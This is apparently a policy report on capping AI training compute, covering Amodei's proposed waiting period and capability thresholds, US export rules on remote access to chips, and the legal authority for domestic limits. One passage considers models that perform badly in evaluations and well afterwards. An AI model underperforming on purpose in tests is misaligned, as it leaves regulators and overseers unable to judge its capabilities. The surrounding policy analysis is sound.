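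Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the fall in its market share doesn't prove it. Some of the fall must come from sales that US law forbade, and that part would have happened even if Chinese chips had not improved. China also had reasons to build its own chips before the controls. A useful test would compare how fast Chinese production of AI chips grew when Nvidia could sell to China fairly freely and when it couldn't. If production grew equally fast in both periods, Huang would lose his best argument. If it sped up whenever the US tightened its rules, supporters of capping China's purchases would have to accept that the cap becomes less effective over time.

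A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, gives some theoretical support to Huang's side. It models a race between two players whose outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. This result concerns what the laggard wants, however, and a country short of chips may be unable to sprint even if it wants to.

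Limits can also offend friendly governments. When the Commerce Department announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. This is a serious objection to allotting chips by country, but a much weaker one to limiting the size of a training run, which would treat French and American companies alike.

How much a cap would hinder university research also depends on its design. A cluster of 300 H100s, which would be large for a university, performs about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, too little to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in that time. Scher and colleagues' treaty would be harder on universities, probably more because of its ban on research into more capable AI than because of its compute limits.

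### Limiting what models can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He accepts that the law should slow AI companies down, but outlines a federal law for frontier companies instead of a pause.

These companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would check it for dangers such as hacking, loss of control and help with biological weapons, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators with employee-level access would work inside each company, as supervisors do at some banks.

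The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is a waiting period. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

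The last element, which Amodei calls pacing, comes closest to a cap. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei describes two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development, either limiting the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable or blocking models based on their capabilities. He prefers the second. The New Indian Express notes that he had already conceded in September that limits on inputs might be "gameable". A limit on capability would apply however efficiently a developer used its compute.

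Amodei rejects compute as the measure for American companies but still relies on it for other purposes. Draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress uses 10^25 FLOP to define the frontier models it covers. He would also restrict China's compute very tightly. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, lists among his demands a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and an end to Chinese remote access to data centres.

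During a waiting period, a company can keep using its old model, so the slowdown depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose a company trains a new model every 180 days, and each new model would make research 20% faster. With a 90-day wait, the company works for 90 days at the old speed and 90 days at 1.2 times that speed. That equals 198 days of work at the old speed, compared with 216 without the wait, a loss of about 8%.

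| Waiting period | Research lost if the new model speeds work up by 20% | Research lost if it doubles the speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 60 days | 5.6% | 17% |
| 90 days | 8.3% | 25% |

The second column of losses is probably too high for now. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the research nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but only part of that gain comes from replacing one model with the next. On these assumptions, Anthropic's own 14 days slowed it very little. The comparison with a control rod holds up, since the rule slows progress more as models get better at research and as new ones arrive more often. A company that trained a new model every 90 days and had to wait 90 days to use it would always be doing its research with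 the previous one. A cap on the size of a training run doesn't cause this delay, because it lets a company use each new model immediately.

The waiting period is harder to enforce than a limit on hardware. The New Indian Express compares it with arms control, where the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic alone decides which of its research counts as exempt safety work. Evaluators inside the company could check some of this, so the plan depends on their having access. A cap on the total FLOP of a training run has the same weakness, so a compute cap is clearly easier to enforce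 than the waiting period only if it limits chips.

An agency that wanted to block training based on a model's capabilities would have to predict what the model will be able to do, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It would also need a measure that works across companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who published their own plan for capability tiers hours after Amodei's essay, suggest perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. FLOP has faults as a measure, but two companies that run the same job and follow the same counting rules should get the same total.

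Amodei's approach would therefore look much worse if evaluators kept underestimating models, for instance because the models performed badly in tests and well afterwards. Someone who wanted to limit capability would then have a reason to limit compute as a crude substitute. If tests proved reliable early in training, the case for a compute cap would weaken considerably, since most of its supporters care about compute only because they can't measure the danger directly.

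Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI policy on his blog thezvi, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they are strong enough to constrain AI companies. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its real policy. The big laboratories already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless somebody can act on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

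The draft bill gives some support to these doubts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Nathan Calvin's criticism that the draft sets an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems. That is hard to reconcile with an essay whose plan centres on blocking them. The draft would also have overridden much state law, so Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. One of Anthropic's lobbyists has since promised to revise it, and Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

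Other critics want a stricter limit on capability. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would also need someone to decide when a model counted as superintelligent.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It went public on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his outline in an essay 11 days later. The company presented its decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks as a safety measure, but Tech Trenches points out that it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Its shares rose by 7% or 8% the morning the essay appeared, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

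The company also has an interest in which measure is chosen. Calvin's list of complaints includes $500 billion of deals for compute, and a cap on compute use would badly hurt a company with commitments on that scale. A waiting period would let it keep using every chip to serve customers. This interest is a reason to check Amodei's argument against compute caps carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The delay does have a drawback, because Google kept releasing new models through October and November.

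### Protection for the companies already ahead

Sacks has made the most specific version of the complaint about concentration. In October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He objects to the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He puts today's frontier models at about 10^27, which is 100 times higher and twice the largest public estimate. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. He also argues, in a post quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, that a start-up that adapts someone else's open model might come under the full regime. A new rival might be unable to absorb compliance costs that large companies can.

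A rough estimate of training costs suggests that he is right about the number. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If an hour costs $2.50 to rent, the bill is:

- about $17.5 million for 10^25 FLOP
- about $175 million for 10^26 FLOP
- about $1.75 billion for 10^27 FLOP

These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve them. Even so, a well-funded start-up could afford a run at the lowest level, and very few could afford one at the highest.

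Drafting can fix much of this. California's law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's uses the same figure. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That reply would be more persuasive if the draft had used a higher number or a similar exemption.

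Raising the threshold doesn't satisfy everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed only at the frontier let the leading companies write them and then shut out competitors. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. The economist George Stigler argued more generally decades ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, applies this argument to Anthropic, which she says needs AI to keep its "effective oligopoly".

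Alex Tabarrok, another economist, replies that companies usually capture regulators over years and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is happening in public, before voters who distrust the industry. His reply seems right about how a law would pass, but less so about the years afterward, when the public has moved on and a small agency is deciding how long a waiting period should last.

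Le Pogam's worry about officials applies more strongly to Amodei's plan than to a flat compute cap, because an agency that judges capabilities has much more discretion than one that adds up FLOP. A flat cap on training runs also restrains the richest companies most, since nobody else can afford to reach it. But it would still favour those that had trained larger models before it took effect. If Congress banned new runs above 10^26 FLOP, a company that had already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 could keep selling it, and a newcomer would have to compete with a fifth of the compute until better methods closed the gap.

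The risk of entrenchment is greater when officials hand out permits or divide up a fixed stock of chips. If they base each company's share on what it already holds, the law would protect the current leaders' position, and newcomers would have to get capacity from their competitors.

California's law took effect in January 2026, so evidence on thresholds should start to accumulate. If new companies keep training models above 10^26 FLOP at the rate expected from falling costs, Sacks and Le Pogam would have less reason to fear a threshold at that level. If developers instead cluster just below it, the threshold is probably discouraging some of them from growing. Either result would be weak evidence about permits or chip allotments, which can shut out a newcomer completely.

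## Does present law reach rented and domestic computing power?

Export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology, and for years BIS held that rented computing time was none of these. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS similarly held that no export occurred when a foreign user ran a program on an American server but couldn't download it.

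This mattered much more once the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of those chips, according to the National Law Review, and data centres there rented them to Chinese companies. BIS responded mildly at first. In May 2025 it told suppliers that cloud training for companies based in China was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag obliges an exporter to ask questions before a sale, but it doesn't forbid the sale.

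### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip sales.

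The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted, wherever the data centre is.

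The rules also cover indirect access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre can need a licence even when its customer is unrestricted, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or merely provides models to one. A French start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run a model for a client in Shanghai might fall within the rule. Operators therefore have to find out what their customers' customers are doing, but many existing contracts give them no right to ask.

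In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. BIS expects a chip seller to get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A seller who needs no licence must still warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

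This presumption means sellers no longer benefit from not asking questions. It is less useful against a data centre that gives false answers, because a seller who receives plausible records and has no reason to doubt them doesn't have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. The data centre's operator would still be breaking the law, but BIS would have to discover the lie abroad.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval. It has excluded data centres that serve restricted companies only with a "commercial recommender system", which is software that ranks or suggests products and content for online shops and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exclusion doesn't cover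 systems with generative models. The exclusion appears to have no upper limit on compute, so a social media company could lawfully rent tens of thousands of chips to recommend videos. The same chips could train a language model if nobody checked what they were running.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, a period that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates will end on 17 February 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline because BIS is slow. The provision also refers to a "significant volume" of compute without defining it, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 figure.

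The rule also covers two other ways to get compute. It requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, probably because the rule restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in China and some other countries to have their own advanced chips made at foreign factories.

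Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports monthly to BIS. According to the National Law Review, the reports must identify the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Together they would form a partial register of American companies' chips in those five countries, which would be very useful to officials enforcing a cap. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so an American company that rents too much compute to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence.

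### How the rule works as a cap

Section 744.24 is a cap with a permit system, since BIS can authorise any larger amount. It limits how much computing power a customer can access at once, not how much computation the customer performs over time. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit but performs only about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. On the same assumptions, renting 757 H100s for a year stays below the limit and provides about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 280 times as much.

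The text adds up access within one data centre or across "linked data centres", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. It does not add up one customer's use across sites that are not linked. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit from each of 14 unrelated operators and have more than 10,000 H100s' worth of compute without any operator needing a licence under section 744.24.

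Section 744.23, an older control from 2023, closes part of this gap as BIS now interprets it. It requires a licence for chips exported for a restricted company, and BIS takes that to include chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. A restricted company that spreads its rentals across many sites therefore can't fill a small data centre by itself. To rent 757 H100s at one site without a licence, it needs a site with at least twice that many. The following cases apply both tests to data centres outside the United States and the five named countries.

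| Data centre | What Chinese companies rent | Share of the site | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 H100s | One company rents all 400 (6.3 million TPP) | 100% | Licence needed under the older control |
| 2,000 H100s | One company rents 700 (11.1 million TPP) | 35% | No licence needed |
| 2,000 H100s | One company rents 900 (14.2 million TPP) | 45% | Licence needed under the new limit |
| Three unlinked sites of 2,000 H100s | One company rents 700 at each (33.2 million TPP in total) | 35% of each | No licence needed, on the wording |
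| 2,000 H100s | Three unrelated companies rent 300 each (14.2 million TPP in total) | 15% each | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the rule doesn't settle whether an operator must add together the compute it provides to all its restricted customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to compute for "a" restricted company, which suggests a separate count for each. But WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests a single total. If each customer has its own limit, a data centre with 20 unrelated Chinese customers could rent them about 15,000 H100s' worth of compute without a licence.

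Because of the gap for unlinked sites, the rule is better at limiting a single large training run than at limiting a Chinese company's total compute. Chips working on one training run have to exchange results constantly, so a company that splits a run between sites has to connect them, and the connection may make them "linked". But a customer could set up that connection with its own software over the internet, and the operators might not know. Researchers have already trained modest models across sites connected over the internet. Running finished models for users, testing small experimental ones and generating synthetic data need much less communication, so a company can divide that work between unconnected sites.

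Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. The advice is ordinary, but it shows how companies will respond to the definition. If BIS wanted a firmer limit, it could count all the compute a customer and its affiliates rent worldwide. Operators would then have to report rentals to BIS or to one another, because no single operator can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

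### Whether BIS has the power

BIS's legal argument rests on its power over a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS says that when a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, their end use changes from a permitted one to a prohibited one. The operator therefore needs a licence, even if it didn't import the chips and nobody has moved them. On this account, BIS is regulating the rental as a use of chips that were already subject to American law.

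This argument is strongest when a seller is about to export a chip. Export licences have long depended on what the buyer intends to do with the goods, and regulators can refuse to let a seller send even ordinary equipment to a missile factory. Refusing to let chips go to a data centre because it will rent them to a Chinese company applies the same principle. It would be odd if BIS could block the sale of a chip to a Chinese company but had to allow its sale to a data centre that would rent it to that company.

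The argument that a rental is a transfer is weaker when the chips have already been delivered, because the same operator keeps the same machines in the same building and only gains a new customer. If that is a transfer, BIS could treat many ordinary business decisions abroad as transfers, and it is hard to see where its power would end. BIS's own conduct also weakens the argument, since the agency had long told companies that rentals were outside the EAR and then supported the Remote Access Security Act.

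According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would extend BIS's authority to remote access by foreign persons to items subject to the EAR, and the House of Representatives has passed it. The Senate has not, and the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale points out that Congress has described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, which weakens the claim that BIS already had this authority.

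The bill's failure is weak evidence that BIS lacks the power, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have, and judges usually give little weight to a bill that Congress didn't pass. But recent Supreme Court decisions make a broad reading of old statutes riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable view. BIS would reply that export control involves national security, where courts have traditionally been more cautious about overruling the executive.

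BIS now says that the 2023 control already covered renting to Chinese companies that were a data centre's main users, and WilmerHale reports that BIS has told violators to disclose their own breaches. This claim about past rentals is the most doubtful part of BIS's position. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", but they seem weaker than that. In May 2025, BIS described cloud training for Chinese companies as merely a warning sign of some other violation, which it would have had little reason to do if these rentals had been illegal since 2023.

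No court challenge to the rule appears to have become public by early December 2026. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the limit and the method of adding up compute. A lawsuit would be difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from the usual statute under which companies sue federal agencies. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait for a penalty and contest that. Chip companies also need BIS's goodwill for their other licences, so a foreign data-centre operator with little new hardware to buy might be the most likely to sue.

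Even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lost a case over existing chips, it would keep considerable leverage. It names "future export restrictions" as the penalty for missing the February deadline, and a data centre that can't buy the next generation of American chips will soon fall behind its competitors. BIS can also send a company a letter requiring it to get a licence for particular shipments. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter treatment under the export rules. These powers depend on operators wanting more American chips, so they are weaker against a company that already has all the hardware it needs or can buy from Huawei.

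### Checking cloud customers

Because the rule doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, a Chinese company can rent more compute from an American data centre than from one in Malaysia before anyone needs a licence. The Remote Access Security Act would probably close this gap, since nearly everything in the United States is subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Without the Act, officials have to rely on what American cloud companies know about their customers.

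*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed a way to use that knowledge. The US government would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, keep records about them and report high-risk ones. The threshold would change over time so that it covered only the largest developers. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage in regulating rentals rather than sales, because a government can't easily get a chip back once it has been sold, while a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

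In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that adopted part of this idea. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule did not cover American customers.

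Commerce doesn't appear to have made the rule final. The rule's identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers. Its reports on AI training were based on President Biden's order of October 2023, which has been revoked. Trump's order appears to remain in force, so Commerce could probably still require identity checks without going to Congress, but it would need a new legal basis for the reports.

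Since November, a data centre in Norway has had to show its chip supplier that it knows who owns its customers. A data centre in Virginia that rents out the same chips has no equivalent duty under export law, though it must still obey sanctions and avoid helping customers break other laws. Some large American cloud companies check their customers anyway, but officials can't enforce a national limit through checks that companies are free to weaken or abandon.

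Checks on customers would also miss some of the most important developers. Google, Meta and xAI train models in data centres they own or control, so there is no customer to check. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so the checks would cover them, but a cap enforced only through cloud companies would give every developer a reason to buy its own chips. Any duty to report rentals above a certain size would need a matching duty for owners to report their own use.

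### Training inside the United States

BIS has no export to license when an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas. The 2018 Act lets BIS control some activities of Americans that involve no export, but these concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, not ordinary AI training.

Biden's 2023 order came closest to regulating domestic training. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing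 power.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to require these reports every quarter and to have them also cover training planned for the next six months. Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the rule. His revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could probably bring back the reports with another order. Critics argued that the Act's power to collect information was meant for surveys of the defence industry and that Biden had stretched it. That objection would be much stronger against a ban, because a power to collect information from a company doesn't include a power to stop what it is doing.

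Several other statutes give officials some hold over domestic compute, though each has a serious weakness as the basis for a cap.

| Power | What officials could do | Why it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export Control Reform Act | License chips that leave the country or change use abroad | Domestic training involves no export |
| Defense Production Act, information | Require reports on training runs and clusters | It provides information but no power to forbid training |
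| Defense Production Act, allocation | Direct scarce goods and services to defence needs | The purpose must be national defence, and civilian markets have extra protection |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | A company using its own chips has no foreign counterpart |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act | Restrict imports that threaten national security | It misses chips that are already installed or made in the United States |

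The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is the most promising for a president who wants to act quickly. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as needed to promote the national defence, and the government used it in 2020 to keep masks and other medical supplies from leaving the country. A president could declare AI chips scarce and reserve a share of them for defence work, which would leave fewer for everyone else. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. Someone who wanted to cap compute because AI might become uncontrollable would have to argue instead that the military needed the chips. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress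 renews them.

Import limits would have a large effect, because most advanced AI chips still come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The United States has used Section 232 to set import quotas on steel, so a quota on chips is conceivable. It would slow the growth of American compute without anyone having to inspect a training run. But the law is meant to protect the country from dependence on imports, and presidents have used it to encourage domestic production. A quota would push chipmakers to expand their American factories, whose output it wouldn't cover.

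A president without a statute to rely on would be in a much worse position. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. An order to halt training at a private company would face the same objection, even if the president believed the country was in danger. The government could refuse to buy from companies that exceeded a limit, but a developer with enough commercial customers could do without the contracts.

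### What a new statute would need

A statute's main provision could be one sentence that bars anyone from training an AI model with more than a stated number of operations without a permit from a named agency. It would be harder to give the agency clear authority over everything needed to enforce that ban. The dispute over section 744.24 shows how much trouble an agency can have when it adapts a power that Congress designed for something else.

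The prohibition would have to apply to the training itself, whether the developer owned the chips or rented them. It would also have to cover training that American companies do abroad. An American company can now rent as much compute as it wants in Norway, provided it isn't serving a restricted company, so a law that covered only training in the United States would encourage developers to train elsewhere. Congress can regulate what American companies do in other countries, but courts assume that a statute applies only domestically unless it clearly provides otherwise.

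Responsibility should probably fall on both the developer and the data centre operator. The developer knows what it is training and can calculate the total FLOP. The operator knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can stop the run. If the law punished only developers, a cloud company would have little reason to look closely at a profitable customer. Operators who bore all the liability would need to see more of their customers' work than many customers would allow. A sensible compromise would make the operator responsible for the customer's identity, chip count and hours, and the developer responsible for the FLOP total.

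The statute would also have to require compute to be added up across sites and affiliated companies, which section 744.24 doesn't clearly do. Otherwise a developer could divide a large run between three subsidiaries or three cloud companies and have each report an amount below the limit. To check the totals, the agency would need the power to demand logs, enter data centres and require reports on large clusters even when nobody suspects a violation. The Defense Production Act could support some of the reporting, but routine inspections are better authorised in the statute itself. The statute should also limit what inspectors may copy, because training logs can contain trade secrets.

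Congress probably has the constitutional power to cap training compute. Training a commercial model is an economic activity, and the chips, electricity and finished product are all sold in national markets. Developers might argue that a training run produces protected speech, citing 1990s cases in which courts treated encryption software as expression. A limit on the number of operations would be easier to defend than a limit on a model's output, because it applies regardless of content. The government would still have to explain why it chose that number, and a court might expect better evidence for a flat ban than for a permit requirement that a developer can satisfy.

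## What happened to volume limits in export rules

Since January 2025, BIS has twice issued rules limiting how many American AI chips another country may buy. The AI Diffusion Rule set a fixed limit for most of the world, but a new administration dropped it two days before exporters had to comply. A January 2026 rule allowed sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, in volumes tied to American sales. These two rules are the closest precedents for a compute cap that faces pressure for growth, although neither was meant to slow AI development as a whole.

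### The quantities in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had two stated aims, national security and American technological leadership. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost without restriction. China, Russia and some 20 other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would normally refuse a licence.

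About 150 countries fell in between. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), this middle tier included Israel, Singapore, and members of NATO and the EU, along with countries that US officials regard as likely routes for evasion. BIS would normally approve applications for each country until it had received 790,000,000 TPP from 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that (BIS, 2025). Chips exported before 2025 didn't count toward this limit. A country whose government gave the US security assurances could receive up to twice as much.

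| Limit | TPP in the rule | In H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| The same country with the full increase for assurances | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
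| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | about 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's allocation. Orders under the small-order allowance needed no licence, so they appear to have come on top of that allocation. Ten unrelated companies in one country that each used the full allowance for three years would have received 807,000,000 TPP in total, slightly more than the country's whole allocation. Sellers cannot see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so the buyer had to certify that it was still under the allowance's limit and tell BIS when it reached it.

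A company from the top or middle tier could apply for approval to run data centres in a named country. BIS's schedule raised an approved company's limit there eightfold in two years, to 320,000 H100s' worth in 2027, more than six times the country's ordinary allocation. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), these chips would not have counted towards the country's total. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set the schedule about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The limit was meant to keep these operators behind the frontier, so it had to rise as the frontier moved.

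Companies from top-tier countries could get a broader approval that set no fixed quantity. They could place up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company that owned 1 million H100s could put 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. If it bought another million, both limits would double.

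The rule also capped training for models that used at least 10^26 operations and whose weights the developer had not published. Without permission from BIS, approved operators could not train such a model outside the top tier, or rent out compute so that a company based outside it could train one. The hardware limits alone would not have prevented such a run, because 320,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic perform 10^26 FLOP in just over nine days.

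This cap applied only to approved operators and mostly to their sites abroad. It would also have loosened without a rule change. BIS exempted any model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, so each release of a stronger open model could raise the amount of training allowed without permission.

### Why officials dropped it

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that BIS also objected to the paperwork for companies. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Gibson Dunn's lawyers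 had predicted in January that much of it would survive, because the new president also wanted to protect America's technological edge and close loopholes in export controls.

There is good evidence that industry opposed the rule. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that Nvidia publicly opposed it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes considerable pushback from American AI companies and US allies, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation. BIS later gave very similar reasons for rescinding it.

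The evidence that this opposition caused the repeal is much weaker. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* describes the decision only as "in line with, if not in response to" what the industry wanted. None of these accounts describes a meeting or internal memo connecting the repeal to the opposition. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within days of taking office, so he might have dropped the Diffusion Rule even if no company had complained. Lobbying probably helped, but nobody outside the government can tell how much.

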